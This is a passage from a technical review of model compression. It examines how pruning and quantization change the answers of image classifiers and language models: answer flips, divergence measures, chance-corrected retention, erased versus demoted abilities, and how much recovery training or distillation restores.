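|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
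| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

An engineer could remove 85% of ResNet20's weights with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. The figure for corrupted images is an average over very different cases. JPEG compression made little difference, but several kinds of random noise reduced the prune potential almost to zero, so nearly any pruning measurably reduced accuracy. VGG16 and WRN16-8 look equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but only WRN16-8 remains easy to prune on corrupted ones.

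The strict margin makes the damage look worse than it was. Averaged over corruptions, ResNet20's extra error reached about two percentage points with unstructured pruning and three with structured pruning. Retraining had apparently kept most of the original function but lost some of its robustness. When Liebenwein and colleagues showed the networks only the tenth of the pixels that mattered most to the unpruned network, the networks pruned from it still classified the images confidently, but a separately trained network did not. The pruned networks also agreed with the unpruned network on noisy images more often than the separately trained one did.

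Much of that robustness came back when Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the images used for both training and retraining, so the smaller networks had enough capacity for it. Robustness also improved, though unevenly, on corruptions left out of training, but these were of the same broad types as the nine included.

### Flips in language models

Language models show the same kind of change in their answers to test questions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a team at Microsoft Research counted flips, the test items on which the original and the compressed model differ in being right or wrong. If a share $b$ of the items goes from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, then

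$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - b, \qquad \text{flips} = g + b$$

so accuracy can stay exactly the same however many items flip, as long as the two shares are equal. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a flip. Including such changes would raise the totals on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%.

In each of the following cases, quantization left accuracy unchanged:

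| Model | Test | Stored at | Accuracy before and after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | GSM8K, school mathematics | 8 bits | 69.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama2-13b chat | ARC Challenge, school science | 4 bits | 50.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama2-7b chat | PIQA, everyday physics | 4 bits | 77.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama2-70b chat | Winogrande, pronouns | 4 bits | 74.9% | 5.8% |
| Yi-6b chat | MMLU, general knowledge | 8 bits | 63.0% | 3.6% |

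Damage corrects about as many answers as it spoils. This seems odd because, on a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model being less confident in its wrong answers. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, the gap in probability between the first and second choice averages 0.76 when the model is right and 0.43 when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily.

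In their figures for this model, the original gets about 632 of 1,000 questions right and 368 wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits changes 5.0% of the right answers, or 32, all of which become wrong. It also changes 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49, and about 24 of those become right. In total, about 56 answers switch between right and wrong, but the number of right answers drops by only eight. About half of the changed wrong answers become right, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

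Many flips are close calls, as many PIEs seem to be, and a flip alone doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning sign and concede that accuracy may be enough when the model's real task closely matches the benchmark. But the models with many flips also tended to write worse. GPT-4 scored their responses in 80 two-part conversations, giving the original Llama2-70b chat 7.43 out of ten and a 4-bit version 7.02. When told to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit version wrongly capitalized the second word of each sentence. The scores are noisy, and some of the smaller models scored higher after compression than before.

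Pruning has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues removed more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13b and, separately, pruned the model with Wanda. MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, but the number of flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right) rose steadily from the start.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because a token that becomes less probable can offset one that becomes more probable. Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13b chat. Under heavy noise, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens that the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. Real compression may not behave like random noise, but the experiment shows that an unchanged perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model still predicts as well as it did.

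In published results, a quantized model often has the same score as its original but gets different items right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a quantized model and its original on the same test items. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of these the models got different items right. Among the 145, the median share of items that flipped between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Across all the comparisons, the median share of flipped items was about five times the median change in accuracy. This ratio was almost the same for community models from 2023 and for newer, gentler quantizations from one vendor, so better methods had reduced the number of flips without making the change in accuracy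 a better guide to how many there were.

None of this evidence involves recovery training, which moves the weights much further than rounding does and could add flips of its own. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. The researchers kept a quarter of the experts in a mixture-of-experts coding model and trained the smaller model on answers written by the original. On two coding tests with 542 problems in total, its score rose by 3.5 points. It solved 43 problems that it had failed before recovery training, but failed 24 that it had solved, which shows that the training can break answers that pruning had left intact. The comparison is with the pruned model, not the original, so some of the 43 may be problems that the original couldn't solve either.

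### From divergence to changed choices

Flips can be counted only when answers are right or wrong. For other text, researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and compressed models, the same measure that distillation minimises. Dutta and colleagues found that it ranks compressed models on MMLU almost exactly as flips do, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But a user can't tell from a divergence of 0.04 how many of the model's decisions have changed.

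Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out the conversion for the simplest decision, which token to rank first. The experiment used 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio recorded how often the two ranked different tokens first. The share of changed choices closely followed a measure called total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

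$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

The share of choices that changed, divided by the average total variation, had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means roughly one choice in twenty has changed. This holds for averages over a text, not for single tokens. If "Canberra" falls from 90% to 70% and "Sydney" rises from 8% to 28%, total variation is 0.20 and the choice stays the same. If the leading token instead falls from 50% to 40% and its rival rises from 45% to 55%, total variation is only 0.10, but the choice changes.

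Converting the Kullback–Leibler divergence takes two more steps:

$$\text{share of changed choices} \approx k\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The square root arises because a small disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the divergence grows with $\varepsilon^2$ because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed choices. The factor $k$ is a bigger problem, since it ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.04 would correspond to 2.6% changed choices at the lowest $k$ and 11% at the highest.

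Most of this variation comes from averaging the divergence over tokens before taking the root. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in a second text one token in 25 has a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first has about five times as many changed choices. GSM8K is more like the second text, because models are nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, the one with the smaller divergence had more changed choices in 11% of cases. Using total variation instead of divergence reduced this to about 1%.

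Neither measure shows how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed choices. The version pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, and the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. The conversion may also fail for recovered models, because it assumes that compression disturbs the probabilities much as random noise would. Layer removal departs somewhat from that pattern, and Felicio didn't test fine-tuned models.

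### Rare facts

Losses that don't cancel out can still go unnoticed if they affect items that few tests contain. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda pruning, quantization and random noise, with no recovery training. Within a model, the short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order however it was damaged.

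Of the facts the intact model knew, the damaged model lost those with rare answers first. For capital cities, Wang and Bagci counted how often a country and its capital appear together in a large open collection of training text. Facts with higher counts tended to survive damage better, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one that is more common in text than the right one. A damaged model would therefore lose few points on a geography quiz made up mainly of well-known capitals, even if it had forgotten many obscure ones.

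Pruned models also began to fail at writing answers before they failed at choosing them from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that answer multiple-choice questions correctly but fail to generate the answers themselves.

### Subtracting the score for guessing

Guessing also inflates retention on multiple-choice tests. Chance-corrected retention, which Wang and Bagci use throughout, subtracts the guessing score $\kappa$ from both models:

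$$\text{chance-corrected retention} = \frac{a_{\text{pruned}} - \kappa}{a_{\text{unpruned}} - \kappa}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of each model. The correction makes a large difference in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026), which follows six abilities of four small language models through layer pruning and recovery training. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.58 on MMLU. After losing seven of its 28 layers it had a retention of 0.57, which corresponds to a score of about 0.33. With a guessing score of 0.25, the corrected figure is

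$$\frac{0.33 - 0.25}{0.58 - 0.25} \approx 0.24$$

The pruned model retained more than half of its original score, but pure guessing would have given it a retention of 0.43. It had kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Recovery training on a million tokens raised the plain retention to 0.67, which corresponds to a score of about 0.39. The corrected retention was about 0.42, so the model still lacked more than half of its original above-chance performance. After pruning, Llama-3.2-1B had a plain retention of 0.76 but a corrected retention of −0.05, so it did no better than guessing. That corrected figure is less reliable because the original model scored only 0.32 and the test had only 300 questions.

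The correction also weakened Dhoka and colleagues' broader finding that the six abilities broke down in almost the same order in all four models. Agreement on that order was 0.92 in plain retention, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.62 after correction. Knowledge and safety had looked robust partly because guessing alone earns some points on both. Tool use and mathematics, where guessing earns nothing, collapsed on both measures.

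### Retention above 1

A recovered model can also score higher than the original. Llama-3.2-1B did so on structured output, which tests whether a model can write data in the JSON format. The original succeeded on 32% of the prompts. Retention was 0.06 after pruning and ranged from 1.13 to 2.02 after recovery training, depending on how Dhoka and colleagues divided the training data among the abilities and which weights they trained. At 2.02, the recovered model succeeded on about 65% of the prompts.

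Recovery can't explain the part above 1, because the original never had that level of skill. The unpruned model wrote the example answers, and Dhoka and colleagues kept only those that were valid JSON. Training on this selection probably taught the pruned model to imitate the original's successes without its failures. This helps someone who needs JSON, but it improves on the original rather than restoring it.

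Such gains can also make up for unrepaired damage when a paper averages retention over several abilities. In the run with the highest JSON score, Dhoka and colleagues gave more recovery data to the abilities that pruning had damaged more:

| Llama-3.2-1B | Unpruned score | Retention after pruning | Retention after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.02 |
| Tool use | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
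| Following instructions | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Safety | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Knowledge | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.09 |

The plain average of the last column is just over 1, which would normally be taken as complete recovery, but the model had regained less than half of its mathematics score. That score may also overstate the model's ability, because the mathematics examples in the recovery data came from the training half of the benchmark. To stop gains on some tests from offsetting losses on others, Dhoka and colleagues count any retention above 1 as 1, which lowers the average to 0.83. This capped average is still nearly twice the retention for mathematics, so they also report each model's lowest retention.

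## Does pruning erase abilities or stop the model from using them?

When a pruned model fails a question that the unpruned model answered correctly, pruning may have erased the answer, so that the model can no longer produce or recognise it. Or it may have demoted the answer, so that the model still gives it a fair probability but ranks something else higher.

The two call for different repairs. Recovery training only has to push a demoted answer back to the top, and a little training on text of roughly the right kind might do that. It has to teach an erased answer again, which works only if the recovery data contain it. *The Benchmark Illusion* sets out how to tell the two apart:

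| Test of the pruned model | If pruning demoted the answer | If pruning erased it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | The model still picks it | The model does no better than guessing |
| Rank of the answer's first token | Near the top | Far down |
| Many sampled answers | Some contain it | Almost none contain it |

Erasing an ability and stopping the model from using it differ in degree. If a pruned model would still write an answer once in a million tries, pruning has technically made the answer less likely rather than erased it, but users will almost never see it.

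### Recognised but not written

*The Benchmark Illusion* tests Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, after one round of pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, with no recovery training. The test is TyDiQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it, with 200 questions in each of nine languages. Pruning damaged the languages very unequally, lowering accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, which left many failures to study.

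The model answered each question in two forms, both before and after pruning. In the open form, it wrote an answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the multiple-choice form, it chose between the right answer and three wrong ones. Of the Bengali questions that the unpruned model got right in both forms, the pruned model got 50% right only in the multiple-choice form. The share was 39% in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. The pruned model got few of these questions wrong in both forms.

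Asked when explorers discovered the Azores, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but not false, since 1427 is in the fifteenth century. The pruned model also picked the right option from the list, and the first token of the right answer ranked third. The marking program accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer, so some of the failures may be changes of wording.

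The multiple-choice form was also very easy. The wrong options are answers to other questions, so the model could often find the right option by picking the one that appears in the passage. Because the passage is in the prompt, the experiment tests reading more than recall of facts stored in the weights.

Ranks and sampling give better evidence of demotion. For questions that the pruned model could answer only in multiple-choice form, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. The researchers also drew ten answers at random for 100 questions in each language:

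| | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten sampled answers is right | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Out of 900 questions, the pruned model answered about 82 fewer correctly than the unpruned model under greedy decoding. But the number of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell by only about six. Some of those right answers are luck, since ten tries give any model more chances. Even so, sampling produced a right answer for 31% of the questions the pruned model got wrong under greedy decoding, compared with 20% for the unpruned model.

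Sampling rescued 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali. Yet Bengali had the highest share of questions that the model could still answer by choosing from a list. Choosing the right option is therefore weak evidence that the model could have written the answer.

Putting one solved example in the prompt also narrowed the gap between the unpruned and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The example contains no information about the new passage, so the pruned model must still have been able to produce the missing answers. The example may have helped partly by showing the short answer style that the marking program accepts.

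### Sampling whole solutions

A few words from a passage are easier to keep in reach than a long solution. Zhang and colleagues tested longer answers after deleting four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

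where the average runs over the problems in the test. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics than GSM8K, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short computer programs.

| Test | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Unpruned, one greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 72.9 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH-500 | 17.7 | 33.4 | 46.9 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| MBPP | 6.6 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval | 2.7 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 20.1 | 75.0 |

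On GSM8K, the pruned model scores higher with 64 tries than the unpruned model does with one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning made the correct solutions less likely but did not erase them.

This comparison favours the pruned model. If it solves a problem once in twenty tries on average, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. The unpruned model would also score higher with 64 tries, but Zhang and colleagues report only its score from a single greedy try. Marking by the final number also helps the pruned model a little, because a sample can reach the right number through faulty working. The result shows that most of the school mathematics was still somewhere in the pruned model's output, but not that the model was as good as before.

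The programming results look more like erasure, since 64 tries still left HumanEval 55 points short, but many small drops in the probability of the right choices can also put a long answer out of reach. Suppose a program depends on 100 choices and the pruned model makes each one correctly 95% of the time. The whole program is then right in about 0.6% of tries, and the chance of getting it right at least once in 64 tries is only about a third. Sampling therefore can't distinguish a lost skill from a slightly weakened one when answers are long.

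### Not following and not stopping

A model can also lose points because its reply has the wrong form, even if the content is correct. Salim and colleagues removed between 10% and 70% of Llama 3.1 8B by deleting attention heads and neurons, and found that instruction following failed first. With 30% removed, the score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to write data in a required format. Knowledge and reasoning scores declined more slowly, and the ability to predict ordinary text lasted longest.

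Guessing explains part of this order, because it earns points on the knowledge tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, but hardly any on IFEval. Instruction following is fragile, but it doesn't always decline first, because the order also depends on the calibration text used to decide what to prune. In another set of runs, Salim and colleagues used passages from books as the calibration text. Removing 10% then cut the GSM8K score from 0.723 to 0.187, but the IFEval score only from 0.764 to 0.702. With GSM8K problems as the calibration text, both scores stayed near 0.71.

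Salim and colleagues also used a program to flag replies that were mostly repetition. On GSM8K, the share of such replies rose from 0.3% in the unpruned model to 27% at 50% pruning. In one problem about three people's ages, the unpruned model correctly worked out that Trent is 32. The pruned model wrote a long string of additions beginning "Trent is 30 + 3 + 3" and gave the answer 9.

Salim and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the lost accuracy comes from a failure to respond coherently. But at 50% pruning, only about 30% of the failures were flagged as incoherent, and the rest were coherent but wrong. An incoherent reply also doesn't show that the model could otherwise have solved the problem.

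Reasoning models offer a clearer case of an ability that survives but goes unused. These models write a long chain of reasoning, close it with a special marker and then give their answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, removed individual weights from several of them without any retraining. They then gave the pruned models MATH-500 problems that the unpruned versions had solved. These are the results for a seven-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply:

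| Weights removed | Right | Finished but wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional errors at 60% were replies that the model never finished. In a separate test on competition problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens barely improved accuracy because the model was usually repeating itself. Of its unfinished MATH-500 replies at 60%, 41% already contained the right answer, typically about 13% of the way through.

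Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model with 60% of its weights removed could still identify when to stop reasoning. They gave it the unpruned model's finished reasoning, and at the point where the unpruned model had stopped, the pruned model gave the closing marker a probability of 0.92. It could still identify the stopping point in that text, but it sometimes never reached one when generating its own. On the competition problems, once the pruned model had repeated an earlier paragraph, the next paragraph was also a repetition 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model.

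The failure to stop accounts for only part of the damage. If 41% also holds for the problems in the table, stopping in time would have added about 7 points to the 77.8%, leaving a loss of about 15 points. The replies that did finish may also overstate the model's ability, because a damaged model is more likely to finish easy problems.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make pruned models finish their replies by adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. In a 14-billion-weight model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy on three tests from 44.0% to 47.1%. The unpruned model scored 71.9%, so the method recovered only about a ninth of the accuracy lost to pruning. The method still left many replies unfinished, so the gain doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses in total by failing to stop.

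### Arithmetic and brackets

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ruled out problems with long replies by using 200 sums with one-digit numbers and one-digit answers. Each answer needed only a single token, and the model only had to rank the correct digit above the other nine.

The first experiment removed one layer at a time and showed that fluency and arithmetic can fail separately. Removing certain middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced its accuracy on the sums and also lowered its GSM8K score, but its text stayed largely fluent. Without its layer 24, Mistral-7B rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its test scores didn't drop.

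In one worked solution, a pruned model still set out the right steps but no longer multiplied correctly. The problem was to find how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. The model calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed 25% of the layers from models of three families. Average accuracy on the sums fell to 29%, where random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%. Recovery training on answers written by the unpruned models restored part of the lost accuracy. Llama came closest to its original accuracy, going from about 60% before pruning to about 50% after recovery training, which is about 80% of its original lead over guessing. Even a version of Llama with half its layers removed did not regain its ability to do arithmetic after training on nearly 100 billion tokens.

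This is good evidence that pruning damages arithmetic itself and not only the writing of solutions. It is weaker evidence of erasure. The test counts only the top-ranked digit, so the correct digit may have fallen to second place, just as the answer about the Azores fell to third. Sampling wouldn't settle this, because ten random guesses among ten digits include the correct one 65% of the time. Whether the answer was demoted or erased matters less for a calculation anyway, because a model that ranks the right digit second still gets the calculation wrong.

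Matching brackets is a similarly basic skill in programming, since code with unmatched brackets fails to run. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, in a program that otherwise had a sensible structure. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased such errors. In models that had lost 25% of their layers, these errors persisted after recovery training, as did references to undefined variables.

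Shrestha and colleagues counted these errors in complete programs, so they can't rule out the effects of generating long outputs, which they could do for the sums. But choosing the right bracket usually depends on a few nearby tokens, so a general loss of coherence probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

### Letting removed weights grow back

Another way to look for erasure is to give the model back its capacity without the information that pruning removed. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, did this with RoBERTa, an older language model that developers usually fine-tune for one task at a time. They took the smallest weights, which pruning would normally remove first, and compared four ways of treating them:

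| Smallest weights before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Keep their values | Free to change |
| Keep their values | Frozen |
| Set to zero | Stay at zero |
| Set to zero | Free to grow back |

If small weights matter only as spare capacity for learning, freezing them should hurt the model's performance, and letting them grow back after pruning should repair the damage. If their values hold something useful, the model should perform well when they are frozen and worse when they are pruned and regrown.

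The results support the second view. The two versions that kept the original values did best. Yin and colleagues could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights with no loss on easier tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and up to 70% on harder ones, such as common-sense questions. Setting the same weights to zero lowered performance considerably, even when fine-tuning could change them again. The model had as many adjustable weights as before but could not relearn what their old values had contributed.

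Yin and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which goes beyond their evidence. They fine-tuned only on examples of a single task, and further training on the broad text of pretraining might have restored more. Their results do show that regaining capacity isn't enough to reverse the loss when the training data lack what the old weights encoded.

They also varied the number of training examples. The more examples a task had, the more weights they could remove before its score fell. One explanation is that having many examples let the model learn the task afresh.

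### How much pruning the ability can survive

A model may still be able to use a skill after light pruning but not after heavier pruning. Zhang and colleagues' model solved 49% of GSM8K problems on a single try with four of its 36 layers removed, but 1.1% with nine removed. With nine removed, it also failed every programming problem, and about 84% of its replies to a mixed set of prompts ended in repetition. When they removed still more layers, it produced incoherent text instead of repeating itself.

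Zhang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that few correct solutions remained after pruning. In this training, the model attempts each problem several times and a program rewards the correct attempts, so it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. With nine layers removed and eight attempts per problem, the four-billion-weight model scored below 1% on GSM8K after training with either of two standard versions of the method. An eight-billion-weight model pruned in the same way reached 14.8% with one version and 1% with the other. The smaller model did far better when training corrected it token by token, so its remaining weights could still support the skill, even though the pruned model almost never displayed it.

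Removing enough weights also damages a model's ability to recognise when to stop. In Nguyen and colleagues' seven-billion-weight model, the probability of the closing marker on MATH-500 was 0.996 with half the weights removed, 0.92 with 60% removed and 0.04 with 70% removed. Up to 60%, the model could still recognise the end of a solution and mainly struggled to reach it, but at 70% it was failing to recognise the end.

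*The Benchmark Illusion* compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights after pruning the same share from each, and found that the effect depended on size. The two largest kept nearly all their multiple-choice accuracy while their written answers got worse, as demotion predicts. In the smaller ones, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy. Larger models may store the same information in several places, so pruning is less likely to remove every copy. But the paper didn't test this explanation, and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, behaved like the large Qwen models.

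Pruning can also erase some abilities and stop the model from using others. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, kept 64 of the 256 experts in each layer of a 122-billion-weight reasoning model. The pruned model got stuck in an endless loop on 44 of 120 programming problems. The unpruned model, stored at the same low precision, did not get stuck on any of them.

Jha then tested two repairs on 130 new problems, penalizing repeated tokens in every test. Stopping any reply that looped and generating another, up to three per problem, raised the number of solved problems from 89 to 104 without changing any weights. Adding small trained corrections to the experts and restoring two experts per layer raised the number to 116. Most of this second gain came from problems on which the model had previously finished with a wrong answer. The pruned model could already solve the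 15 problems gained by generating new replies, though any model gains something from extra tries, but solving the further 12 required changing the model.

Whether pruning erases an ability therefore depends on the ability and on how much of the model is removed. After light pruning, the model mostly keeps its ability to find answers in a passage and solve school mathematics problems, but it ranks correct answers lower than before, so recovery training mainly has to restore the old ranking. One-step arithmetic and programming are damaged more, and once a quarter of the layers is removed, correct solutions to school mathematics problems also become too rare to find by sampling. In these cases, recovery training has to rebuild part of the skill, and the result depends much more on the content of the recovery data.

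## How much comes back, and what decides it?

Recovery training repairs some skills much more fully than others. After losing a quarter of its layers, a model can regain most of its multiple-choice scores while staying well below its old level in mathematics and programming. The outcome also depends on which parts are removed, what text the model trains on, what signal it gets from that text and how long the training lasts.

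### Choosing answers and writing them

In their main experiment, Shrestha and colleagues limited themselves to one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. They deleted about a quarter of each model's layers, those with the lowest Block Influence. They then trained low-rank adapters for one pass over about 90,000 prompts from a public collection called Dolci, using answers that the unpruned model had written. Retention came out as follows:

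| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average of the four written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% | 42.1% |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions of the two programming tests, and XSUM asks for short summaries of news articles.

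Guessing explains part of the gap between the two kinds of test. When scores are corrected for chance, Llama's average retention on the seven multiple-choice tests falls from 90% to about 76%, while its mathematics and programming figures hardly change. Llama still kept more of its multiple-choice ability than of its programming ability, but by a smaller margin. Mistral's 71.5% retention on MBPP+ is also less impressive given that the unpruned model solved only about 13% of those problems.

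Retention depended heavily on the source of the training answers. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned Llama on the answers that came with Dolci, its average retention on the written tests was 32%, about half of what it reached with the unpruned model's answers. More than half of the difference came from XSUM, where retention was 7% with Dolci's answers and 75% with the unpruned model's. On GSM8K, the figures were 47% and 76%. A likely reason is that answers by other writers pull the model towards a new style while training is still repairing the damage from pruning.

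Llama kept much more of its score when fewer layers were removed. With two layers removed, it kept 86% of its average score on the written tests after recovery training and produced text 10 to 15% faster. With eight removed, it kept 63% and was about 30% faster.

### Training on the test's own problems

General instruction data might contain too little mathematics. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues retrained three pruned models on data from GSM8K. The unpruned version of each model answered every problem in GSM8K's training set eight times. The pruned version then made two training passes through about 54,000 of these answers, updating all its weights. For Qwen, the researchers also used GSM8K to choose which layers to prune, repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal lowered the score on the training problems the least.

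| Model | GSM8K after pruning | After training | Unpruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | – | 11.3% | 46.1% | 25% |

All three models stayed far below their originals even on the kind of problem they had trained on. So neither a lack of mathematics in the recovery data nor the use of adapters can fully explain the gap.

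These scores are not upper limits, however. In the main experiment, Llama had also lost eight layers with the lowest Block Influence, and it reached 60.1% on GSM8K after training only adapters on Dolci. That is almost nine points more than it scored after training on GSM8K's own problems. GSM8K's training set has only 7,473 problems, and eight answers to each add little variety. Qwen did better with GSM8K's problems, scoring 65.2%, compared with 51.9% after similar pruning and training on Dolci.

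### Minitron after 94 billion tokens

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a model that had received far more training after pruning. Nvidia had made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling the unpruned model into the remaining layers on about 94 billion tokens. The public checkpoint had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on Dolci prompts with self-generated answers. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+.

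They put Minitron's retention at 49% and 34%. The first figure implies an unpruned GSM8K score of about 49%, much lower than the instruction-tuned Llama's 79.3%. Measured against that Llama, Minitron's retention would be only 30%. Minitron is also the half-depth Llama whose one-digit arithmetic fell from 58% to 13% after pruning and never recovered.

This is weak evidence about what recovery training can achieve in general. Minitron lost twice the share of its layers that the other models did, and Nvidia chose the layers and the data differently. The checkpoint had also completed only part of Nvidia's recipe. Shrestha and colleagues note that Nvidia reports better results after fine-tuning on mathematics and code, instruction tuning, and training on preferences between answers. But these later stages can also teach mathematics afresh, so a high score after them wouldn't show that the original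 ability had come back.

### Correcting the pruned model's own text

On-policy distillation suits pruned models because it trains them on their own text, correcting mistakes that fixed recovery data doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which much of a pruned model's lost quality returned when only the tokens it generated passed through all the original layers. This suggests that a good part of the damage builds up as the model generates text.

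They compared the training signals on Qwen3-4B-Instruct after removing nine of its 36 layers. Every method used the same prompts and 710 training steps.

| Training | Who wrote the text | Target at each token | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 5.71 |
| Fine-tuning | The dataset's authors | The next token | 25.9 | 9.4 | 26.8 | 21.19 |
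| Fine-tuning | The unpruned model | The next token | 32.8 | 12.2 | 29.9 | 28.60 |
| Distillation | The dataset's authors | The teacher's probabilities | 29.3 | 9.6 | 29.3 | 30.52 |
| On-policy distillation | The pruned model | The teacher's probabilities | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 48.46 |
| Unpruned model | – | – | 88.1 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 75.17 |

A model that fails all eight tests still averages 5, because GPT-5.5 grades the answers on four of them from 1 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues multiply those grades by ten. The pruned model's average of 5.71 is therefore close to complete failure. Measured from 5, ordinary distillation regained 36% of the unpruned model's lead, and on-policy distillation regained 62%.

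Recovery remained uneven across skills. The on-policy model scored 7.94 on summaries, compared with 8.86 for the original, but it solved fewer than half as many MATH-500 problems. It did worst on open questions, scoring 2.04 to the original's 4.38.

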